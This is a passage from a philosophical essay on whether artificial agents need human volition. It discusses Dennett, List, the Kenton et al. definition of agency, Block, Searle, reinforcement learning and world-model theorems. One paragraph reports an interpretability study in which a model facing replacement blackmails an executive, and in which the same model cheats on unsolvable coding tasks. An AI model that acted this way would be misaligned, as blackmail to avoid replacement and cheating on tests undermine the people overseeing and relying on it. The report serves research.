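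Some of her evidence is also out of date. In 2021, Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. A user can now tell a language-model agent that a database change would delete records a customer still needs, and the agent will often choose another method. Véliz could reply that the customer's loss still does not matter to the agent. But that reply relies directly on the agent's lack of feeling, because she can no longer point to a difference in how it behaves.

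Véliz considers the functionalist objection that a machine is a moral agent if it responds to moral reasons as people do. She doubts that machines ever will, because she thinks morality cannot be reduced to rules. For example, a robot with a rule against making people cry would never vaccinate a child. She worries more that companies will escape blame if people treat the algorithms they build as responsible. This is a serious practical concern and a reason to be careful about calling machines responsible, but it does not show whether machines are moral agents. Even if a machine is a moral agent, the company that built it can also be responsible for what it does, as employers often are for what their employees do.

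### Emotion-like patterns in language models

Researchers have looked inside language models for something that plays the role of emotion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), by Ala Tak and colleagues, examines how models infer what a person in a described situation feels. Psychologists explain many emotions by appraisals, which are judgements about things like whether an event is pleasant or who caused it. Tak and colleagues found that models represent these appraisals internally, and that altering the representations changed the models' answers about the person's emotion in the directions the psychological theory predicts. This shows that models use a structured understanding of other people's emotions, but not that emotion plays any part in the models' own choices.

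Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed those choices in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the model's internal activity to find a pattern for each emotion. They then checked whether the patterns appeared in other situations. For example, when they tested messages about taking a painkiller that differed only in the dose, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

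The researchers next added or removed patterns while the model worked. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail the executive, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Although nobody designed them to, these patterns therefore serve some of the functions that Simon and Damasio assigned to emotion, since they respond to a situation and influence what the system does about it. Artificially strengthening a pattern shows that it can affect behaviour, but is weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary use.

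Anthropic's researchers call these patterns functional emotions and say that they do not imply any experience. A model that has learned to predict human writing has to represent fear and desperation, because people write differently when they feel them. The patterns also respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters, so an active "afraid" pattern may not represent the model's own state. Their effect on behaviour does not show that the model feels anything, because Véliz's zombies would show the same effects and by definition feel nothing. The patterns are also not a concern in Yin and Wu's sense. Fear helps to protect the organism's body that produces it, but the computers that run Claude work equally well whether the "desperate" pattern is strong or weak.

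## Accounts of agency that do not refer to human mechanisms

Anyone who denies that a machine needs emotions or a living body to act still has to say what it does need. Defenders of the functional view describe what an agent's states do, in terms that apply equally to people, companies and programs. They disagree about how much to require of the system's internal workings, and their critics think every such account leaves out something that people have.

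### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, you start with the system's physical state and apply the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, which is how people use an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, you work out what the system should believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

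Predicting the next step in the payment repair from the physical stance would require following billions of operations in the computer's circuits. From the intentional stance, you need to know only that the agent wants the failures to stop and has just read that two processes wrote to the same record. You can then predict that it will try to keep the processes from interfering with each other. You may not guess that it will use a lock, but you can rule out nearly everything else it might do.

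List quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. This definition can seem too broad. You can predict a thermostat by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer, yet few people think a thermostat believes anything. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case because he saw no sharp line between it and more complicated systems.

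Dennett's definition also seems to make agency depend on the observer, since a cleverer observer might not need the intentional stance at all. He replied by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would know how an investor's fingers will move to order some shares. But unless they also saw the investor as wanting the shares, they would miss a real pattern, which is that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

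### List's stricter test

List treats the success of the intentional stance as a sign of agency, not as its definition. He also sets a stricter standard than Dennett. In his view, we should see a system as choosing only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do.

A chess computer fails this test. It considers every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, so you could say it chooses the move it likes best. You could also say it follows a fixed rule that leads from each position on the board to the next. List thinks the second description works just as well and is in some ways simpler, so we don't need to treat the computer as a chooser. The same goes for the thermostat. For people, there is no workable substitute for explanations such as "she voted for that party because she wanted lower taxes".

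The second of List's three conditions for free will is that the agent has alternative possibilities. List argues that a deterministic program can meet this condition, even though its exact state determines what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The description "the agent has read the logs and is weighing a lock against a queue" fits a vast number of exact internal states. Some of them lead to a lock and others to a queue, so both options are open at this level. A tossed coin also has open outcomes in this sense but chooses nothing, so alternative possibilities matter only in a system that already qualifies as an agent. List does not require choices to be unpredictable. Because he dislikes alcohol, his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

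One weakness of List's test is that its result partly depends on what people can explain. If researchers learned to explain everything a language-model agent does without mentioning goals, we would have less reason to call it an agent, although nothing inside it had changed. List can reply that such an explanation might still not identify what made the difference to a particular action, which is the subject of his third condition.

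### Testing what made the difference

The third condition is causal control, which requires an agent's actions to depend on its intentional states. For List, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

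List gives the example of a vote in a committee. He raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had been sitting in a different chair.

The same test can be applied to the payment repair in four steps.

1. Choose an action and a state that might explain it. Here the action is adding the lock, and the state is the agent's intention to stop two processes from writing to the same record.
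2. Remove the state and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, give the agent logs that point to a faulty network connection. If it no longer adds a lock, the first counterfactual seems to be true.
3. Keep the state and vary the circumstances. Let the logs show the collision again, but rename the files and reword the request. If the agent still adds a lock, the second counterfactual seems to be true.
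4. Compare the intention with a low-level cause, such as the exact pattern of numbers inside the model when it decided. Renaming a file would have changed that pattern slightly, and the agent would still have added the lock. The exact pattern therefore fails the first counterfactual, and the intention is the better explanation.

An agent that added the lock only because it was copying code that contained one would give different results.

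| What the tester changes | Agent that acts on its diagnosis | Agent that copies the code |
|---|---|---|
| The logs point to the network | No lock | Lock |
| The files have new names | Lock | Lock |
| The code it consults contains no lock | Lock | No lock |

Both agents might write the same explanation in their notes, so the notes alone cannot distinguish them. Testing with new logs is still imperfect, because they change more than the agent's intention. A more direct test would change the model's internal state without changing the logs.

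The second counterfactual also excludes many deviant causal chains. For example, the agent's goal did lead to the crash when its long notes filled the disk and stopped one of the processes, but the process would have kept running with a larger disk. Some deviant chains still pass, because a climber who lost his grip whenever he thought of dropping his companion would satisfy both counterfactuals without letting go intentionally.

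### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it selects its actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

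Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slips the other way. Let p be the probability that it ends up where it tried to go, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first term is the probability that the mouse reaches the right-hand square and the cheese is there. The second is the probability that it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. Kenton and colleagues set p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, which gives 0.675 + 0.025, or 0.70. The best choice depends on p and q.

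| p | q | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A real mouse could learn about each change over repeated trials and switch sides. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do just as well in the first row, but it would not switch in the second, so it is not an agent.

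Experiments like these can also show an agent's goals. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. A thermostat does not adapt when its actions have different effects. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat connected. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, it switches the cooler on and leaves it running as the room cools to 17 °C. But if the designers had known that the machine would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round.

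They treat most trained game-players similarly. Suppose a program learns by trial and error that pressing right earns points. Its developers then freeze it, so it stops learning, and reverse the controls. It keeps pressing right and runs into a wall. If they train it again with the controls reversed, it learns to press left. Only the training process adapts to the change.

Kenton and colleagues count the training process because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The frozen program presses right because doing so earned points during training, and a tester who ignored that training could not distinguish this from a lucky habit. The same may be true of a bacterium. If sugar became poisonous, an individual bacterium might keep swimming towards it, while its species would adapt over many generations.

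Counting the designers as part of the system makes it unclear what the agent is. A thermostat with its designers passes the test easily because the designers are already agents. A hammer with its makers would also pass, since the makers would have shaped it differently for different nails. The game-player is a better case because nobody has to decide which button it should press.

A language-model agent can sometimes adapt even when its developers have frozen the model. Suppose a payment team changes a command so that it deletes a service instead of restarting it, and says so in the documentation. An agent that reads this and uses another command has adapted to the change. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell humans about such changes in ordinary language, and it is now easy to tell software agents too.

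The definition still depends partly on the observer, because the tester chooses which variables to include and that choice affects the results. If the tester left out the cheese and recorded only where the mouse went, the same procedure would identify the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

### Agency as a matter of degree

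*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agents by seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, instead of trying to draw a line between agents and other systems. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts itself from time to time to check for dust. The paper calls both modest agents, unlike a grain of sand that follows a path similar to the larva's because the current carries it.

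The philosopher Leonard Dung also profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. The two accounts overlap a good deal.

| Capacity in Chai and Railton | Nearest dimension in Dung | What the software agent does in the payment repair |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the world, itself and its options | Acting for reasons | Records what the logs show and what it could try |
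| Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Works to end the failures, a goal the engineer gave it |
| Expectation of how good each option would be | Acting for reasons | Predicts that a lock will work better than the database change |
| Decision-making | Acting for reasons | Selects the lock |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Long-term planning | Works through a series of steps and checks for new failures |
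| Learning from unexpected results | None of its own | Drops its first explanation when the failures continue |
| Autonomy, or using the other capacities without outside control | Autonomy | Works for hours without help, after the engineer starts it |
| None of its own | Ability to affect the world directly | Changes the files itself |

A profile can show that the software agent plans far better than the larva but depends more on others to set it going. It also makes the question of whether human volition is a prerequisite less clear-cut. If agency comes in degrees, builders can start with a vacuum cleaner and add capacities, and the question becomes which capacities, if any, require human mechanisms. Chai and Railton leave open whether artificial agents would need emotion or consciousness to solve problems as generally as humans do.

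van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that a threshold is still necessary, because we treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. People rely on a machine but trust an agent, for example. They call something an agent only if things can be up to it. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. On their account, what an agent does and which goals it forms always depend on its own history, its abilities and its surroundings, and its actions and goals change these in turn.

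Their practical point is good, but it does not require a single threshold. People let a dog choose its path through a park but not sign a contract. How much to trust a software agent may likewise depend on the capacity that a task requires.

### Companies as agents

Companies pursue goals but do not have a single psyche. A company can outlive all its members and own property that belongs to none of them. As Chai and Railton point out, it can also be politically neutral even when every member has strong political views. Courts hold companies accountable without assuming that they have moral emotions.

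Companies also generally satisfy List's counterfactuals. Suppose an airline cancels a route because it has a policy of dropping routes that lose money. It would have kept the route without the policy, but given the policy, it would have cancelled the route even if a different manager had signed the order. The policy made the difference, rather than the particular thoughts of the manager who signed.

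List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who answers the objection that companies are only puppets of outside forces by arguing that a company can respond to reasons of its own. A defender of the replication view has a better objection: a company acts only through people, each of whom has the full human machinery of volition. The example shows that an agent does not need feelings or a single mind of its own, but it does not show that agency can exist in a system with no human mechanisms. It is also weak evidence against the knowledge claim, because the merchants who founded companies without any science of the will used people as the parts.

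Companies also show that agents can be hard to count. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a human and a robot with a shared goal, it merged the two into one agent. They regard this as an error to fix in future work, but for a well-run company, merging people who share a goal might be the right result.

### Block's machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though its replies would seem as intelligent as a person's.

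A similar machine could repair the payment service by looking up each action in a table that covers every possible series of messages. Nobody could build it, because if each of 50 steps could produce any of 1,000 messages, the table would need about 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block asked whether such a machine would be intelligent if it existed, so this does not answer his question.

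The look-up machine is a serious problem for anyone who defines agency purely by behaviour. You could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance. If you told it that a command now deletes services, it would also stop using that command, because its table contains an entry for that message. It therefore seems to satisfy the definition in *Discovering Agents*, at least when the tester announces the change in words.

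Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on that definition but add a requirement that would exclude the look-up machine. On their account, an agent must act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The machine's table lists what to do next but does not represent what would happen as a result.

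A functionalist can also exclude the look-up machine on the more general ground that a single belief has to influence many behaviours. If the software agent believes that two processes are colliding, that belief should help to explain why it adds a lock, what it writes in its report and how it answers a colleague's question. If the belief changed, all three should change with it. In the look-up machine, each response has its own entry, and you could rewrite one without affecting the others, so nothing in the machine functions as a belief.

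The functional view therefore differs from behaviourism, which defines mental states by outward behaviour alone. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) compares the behavioural approach to a field biologist watching an unfamiliar species, and the architectural approach to a physiologist studying how an animal works. A functionalist who excludes the look-up machine takes the architectural approach.

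The structure a functionalist requires of an agent need not be human. A trained network might have states that combine and serve many purposes, as a brain does. Builders would have to produce this structure, but they would need to understand it in advance only if training could not produce it without that understanding.

### Searle and borrowed meaning

John Searle's objection applies even to a machine with the right organisation. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person follows the rules and produces answers that look like a native speaker's, but understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that a machine could think only if it had equivalent powers.

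The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head, and would still not understand Chinese.

Wong explains how this objection extends to agency. If acting requires reasons, and having reasons requires understanding, then a machine that understands nothing cannot act. Wong adds that very simple actions, such as those of single-celled organisms, may not require reasons.

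If Searle is right, engineers have some reason to study the brain first, because he did not say exactly which of its causal powers matter. But engineers might reproduce those powers without knowing it, and the powers would explain understanding, not volition in particular.

Searle also distinguished original intentionality, which a thought has in itself, from derived intentionality, which words on a page have because people give them meaning. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) uses this distinction against language models. If you think "there is a dog in the yard", your thought means something to you, and you are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it.

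Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions and recognise them as its own, which in turn requires original, or intrinsic, intentionality. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text and usually selects one partly at random. Keshet says this randomness makes the output vary but does not make it a choice. He says the same of models that reason in several steps before they answer, because they select among lines of reasoning by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

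Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but List would agree, since his account does not depend on randomness. Keshet's reply to functionalists is less convincing. He says that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This objection works against behaviourists, but functionalists also consider the internal states between input and output. Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be entirely physical, so he needs to explain which physical difference gives it to brains and not to computers.

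Keshet argues in part that models trained only on text connect symbols to other symbols and never to the world. He thinks models that also process images or sound are still poorly connected to it. But if the software agent believes it has fixed the service and the next payment fails, its belief is false. Unlike a thermometer, which cannot check its own reading, the agent can discover the error and try something else. Keshet could reply that the agent is only manipulating more symbols, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against him.

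Dennett rejected the distinction between derived and real goals. He imagined a person building a robot to protect their frozen body for several centuries. The robot's goals all derive from its maker's, yet it has to plan, negotiate with others and perhaps adopt aims its maker never considered. Dennett argued that people are in the same position, because natural selection designed them to preserve their genes. If derived goals were not real, people would have no real goals either. A defender of Searle can answer that natural selection has no purposes to pass on, so human intentionality cannot derive from it the way a thermometer's derives from its users.

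### Whether current systems qualify

The philosopher Frank Martela argues that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". He uses much the same three conditions as List, who aims to provide criteria, not to settle whether any existing system meets them. List does say that more and more AI systems seem to need describing as agents. But List objects to Martela's contrast between functional and physical free will, because it might suggest that the functional kind is second-rate. List holds that free will exists only at the level at which we describe agents, so he thinks there is no separate physical kind that machines could lack.

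In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) credit a bacterium with basic agency but deny it to current AI systems. They call these systems' goal-directedness "more apparent than real" and argue that the systems pursue objectives that people set and cannot adapt to new contexts. They also compare the systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' values and the systems cannot critically revise them.

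The claim about adapting no longer fits software agents, which change their plans during a task when something unexpected happens. The claim about objectives is stronger, but it is unclear why it does not also exclude the bacterium, which did not choose to seek sugar. Formosa and colleagues can answer that the bacterium's goal serves its own survival, but that answer relies on the enactive condition that an agent must have norms of its own, which a functionalist has no reason to accept.

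van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents. But they suggested that one might become an agent if developers combined it with a lasting memory and with tools for acting on the world. Many software agents now have both. Whether they meet the proposed threshold depends on whether they form goals of their own, and the authors on both sides would describe the payment repair differently in just this respect. Martela could point to the goal of adding a lock, which nobody gave the agent, while Formosa and colleagues could point to the goal of ending the failures, which the engineer did.

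## How engineers build agents without a theory of the will

Engineers have built systems like the one that repaired the payment service, though philosophers may disagree about whether it is an agent. The knowledge claim holds that people cannot put a mechanism into a machine unless they first understand it, so what these engineers had to know beforehand is evidence for or against that claim.

### Reinforcement learning

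In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a state, which describes its situation, and selects an action. It then receives a numerical reward and a new state. Training favours actions that lead to a high discounted return, which, as in the model of the hungry animal, is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1.

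Suppose a robot starts at a desk, with a hall to its right and a charger beyond the hall. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, which ends the trip, and nothing for any other move. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every move it corrects the estimate for that move:

new estimate = old estimate + α[reward + γ(best estimate in the new state) − old estimate]

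The number α sets the size of the correction. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero, the estimates for moving right change as follows.

| After trip | Moving right from the desk | Moving right from the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

On the first trip, the robot learns only that the last move was good. On the second, the move from the desk leads to a state that already has a high estimate, so the estimate for that move rises. The robot eventually heads for the charger from the desk, although nobody rewarded it for leaving the desk.

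The designer has to decide what the state includes, which actions are available, what earns a reward and how heavily to discount later rewards, but doesn't need to know the way to the charger or how a person would decide to go there.

Reinforcement learning owes something to the study of animals. Psychologists had long known that animals tend to repeat behaviour that brings them something good, and computer scientists turned this idea into mathematics. A defender of the knowledge claim can fairly count this as understanding before building. But the principle is about learning, and psychologists knew it long before anyone had a good account of how people form intentions or keep to them.

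### How a language-model agent is made and run

Developers make a language model by pretraining it on a very large amount of text. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the passage is "The disk was full, so she deleted the old" and the next word is "logs", training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "logs" more probable. The error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the error from 2.30 to 1.61.

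After pretraining, engineers train the model further on tasks. They may show it examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is what the model writes next, and the reward might be 1 if a program it wrote passes its tests and 0 if not. Chai and Railton describe the pretraining algorithms as relatively generic and point out that nobody guides these models with explicit rules.

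To turn the model into an agent, engineers add what van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call a harness. This is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it asks for and keeps track of the state of the task. Suppose that after the payment repair, the engineer asks the agent why another team's daily report is now late. The work might go like this:

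1. The harness gives the model the request, a list of tools, and saved notes from earlier work, which mention the new lock.
2. The model writes a request to read the report program's log. The harness fetches the log, which shows that the program waited 40 minutes for access to the payment records.
3. The model writes that the lock may be responsible and asks for the report program's code. The code turns out to demand exclusive access, although it only reads the records.
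4. The model writes a change that makes the program read from a copy instead. The harness saves the change and runs the tests. One fails, because the copy lacks that day's refunds.
5. The model adds a command to refresh the copy first. The harness runs the tests again, and they pass.
6. The model writes a summary for the engineer and a note for later. It asks for no more tools, so the harness ends the loop.

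The model keeps no memory from one step to the next. The harness resends the earlier messages and results each time, so the failed test can influence the next change.

The builders had to understand programming, statistics and the tools, but they did not have to write a rule for suspecting a recent lock when a report is late, or know how an engineer comes to suspect one. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. This definition does not refer to human mechanisms either.

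According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), brains are organised to control a body through layers of feedback, and their ability to predict is a by-product. Developers build language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a model to predict text and then fitting it for control. The paper argues that this makes it easier to swap tools and supervise the system, but creates a bottleneck between the model and the code around it. In the example, the model receives only the information about the late report that the surrounding code passes to it. If the paper is right, such agents should have the most trouble with tasks that need fast, continuous control, which is a testable version of the capability claim.

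### Flight, the bitter lesson and brain copying

People who expect engineers to succeed without a theory of the will often compare agency to flight. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and nobody had to work out how a bird's muscles and nerves produce a wingbeat in order to build them.

But the Wright brothers did watch how birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and they measured lift in a wind tunnel. Aeroplane designers needed to understand lift, which applies to birds and machines alike. A defender of the prerequisite thesis can therefore say that volition is like lift, which aeroplanes need too, rather than like flapping, which they don't. The analogy can't settle whether that is right. But the Wrights learned about lift by testing model wings, so even if agency depends on a similar general principle, engineers might find it by experimenting with machines instead of studying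 humans. The analogy also doesn't help with the constitutive claim, because everyone agrees that an aeroplane flies, while people disagree about whether a machine acts.

Engineers sometimes also build machines before anyone understands the general principles behind them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot began the science that explains their efficiency.

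In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) goes further. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress then leveled off and general methods that used much more computing power overtook them. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods by which a system can discover things for itself.

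If Sutton is right, trying to understand volition first could even slow engineers down. The belief-desire-intention systems fit the pattern fairly well, since people had to write their plans by hand, while language models now generate plans. But Sutton's evidence comes mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising a word. It is less clear what a system should search for when the task is to decide which goals are worth having. Sutton also accepts that relying on human knowledge need not conflict with relying on computing power, though he thinks it usually does in practice.

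Evolution and brain copying are more direct challenges to the knowledge claim, because they would work even if an agent must be like us inside. Chai and Railton explain how agency could evolve from parts that were not agents. Even a very limited ability to pursue goals helps an organism survive, and survivors can pass on improvements. Engineers already use this process on a small scale, as in the simulated robots that evolved to respond to danger. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to evolve something like a person, so this route may never be practical.

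Copying a brain would mean scanning its cells and connections in enough detail for a computer to reproduce their activity. The copiers would have to understand how a nerve cell responds to its inputs, but not how billions of them produce a decision. The practical obstacles are severe. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, but it did not record how strongly each connection acts. Among people who hold a replication view, those who think agency requires a living body would also reject the copy as incomplete. The rest would consider a successful copy a genuine agent, even though its makers might know no more about volition than neuroscientists do today.

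### Borrowing from human text

A better defence of the knowledge claim appeals to the training data. Developers train language models on text full of plans, promises, excuses and second thoughts, all written by people with human volition. A model that learns to continue such text may reproduce part of that volition. On this view, the software agent keeps looking for the fault because many human engineers did so and wrote about it, and the agent's developers still relied on human volition through the text it produced.

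AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system that learned without human examples. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it began with random moves and knew nothing about chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) except the rules. It played against itself and learned to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win, then used those estimates to guide its search. Within 24 hours it played all three games at a superhuman level and had beaten a champion program in each. Chai and Railton report that its developers argued it played better as they removed human input.

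AlphaZero shows that a system can pursue a goal skilfully without learning from human examples, but it doesn't show that a system can gain a general ability to act that way. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that although one design learned chess, shogi and Go, each game needed its own network, and a network that had learned chess could not play Go well. The rules also gave AlphaZero a perfect simulation to practise in and a definite result for each game. An agent using a payment service gets neither. The software agents that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks are first trained on human text, so broad competence may well require learning from human examples in practice.

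But borrowing the mechanisms of volition does not require understanding them, just as recording a singer does not require knowing music theory. The developers who collected the text did not have to know which parts of it reflect commitment, self-control or a change of mind. If language models have acquired some of the mechanisms of volition from that text, then people have put mechanisms into a machine without understanding them, which would be impossible if the knowledge claim were true. At most, the argument from borrowing shows that humans had to have volition before anyone could build these agents.

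It is also uncertain how much of the mechanism behind human decisions can be learned from text. Writing records what people decided and the reasons they gave, but not how their brains determined when to move. A model could learn to write "I have decided to add a lock" without having any state that works like a decision.

Research on language is a precedent. Chai and Railton recall that many theorists in the 1960s thought people could produce endless new sentences only because they were born with rule-governed structures, such as a universal grammar. Language models later learned to write fluently without anyone building in such rules. They learn very differently from children, so their success does not show how people produce language. But engineers built them without a correct theory of human grammar, which researchers still lack.

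### World models that nobody installed

According to the convergence claim, broad training produces some of the inner structure of natural agents without anyone designing it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved a theorem that supports part of this claim. They define a world model as estimates of how likely each outcome is after each action in each state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that agents do not need such a model because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent could be good at many goals without one.

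They assume a simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. Someone gives it a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must do so at least 72% of the time.

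The theorem says that anyone who can observe what such an agent does when given different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If P is the true probability of some outcome and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.216 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.068 for 101 steps and 0.022 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can reliably achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world.

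In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with a probability of 0.7, and the tester wants to find this number by watching the robot. The tester tells the robot to push the door ten times and aim for one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each result requires a different first move, so the robot's first move shows which one it is aiming for. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so it can only do well by aiming for the likelier result.

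| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The best choice switches when r reaches 7, so the tester can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. If the door opened 40% of the time, the switch would come at 4. A robot that knew nothing about the door could not switch at the right value of r for every door. If the robot sometimes chooses badly, the tester can only find a range in which the switch should occur, which makes the estimate less precise.

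The result does not cover agents that optimize only for what happens next. A robot that has one push to open a door needs to identify which door opens more often, but not how often. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

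Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. He also showed that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem implied. He noticed that, oddly, an agent that sees little or nothing can achieve a goal without knowing it, and that in the cases used in the proof, it can wander at random after making the right first move. He warned that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

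These theorems count against the knowledge claim, at least for one part of agency. Designers do not have to build a world model into an agent or know how people represent the world, because training that makes the agent general enough will also give it a world model. Richens and colleagues draw a different practical lesson, that engineers can't avoid modelling the world and might as well tackle it directly. *Agency as a functional kind* identifies agency with the ability to model the results of one's possible actions. If that is right, the theorems imply that general training produces at least the information that agency depends on.

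The theorem does not show that the agent uses the information as a person would. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, the term means only that a tester could extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent plans with them. This is a weak condition. The theorem would also apply to Ned Block's look-up machine if its table contained a good first move for every goal, although nothing in that machine functions as a belief. To find out whether a trained network has the kind of structure a functionalist requires, researchers have to look inside it.

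The theorem also doesn't cover desire or emotion. The tester supplies every goal, and the agent only has to pursue it well. An agent could satisfy the theorem without preferring any goal to another, starting anything by itself or minding when it fails. The emotion-like patterns that Anthropic found in its model are better evidence of convergence on emotion, but they came from training on human text, so the model may have copied them from people. Any general agent needs a world model, but nobody has proved that it also needs emotions such as fear.

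### The analogy with machine vision

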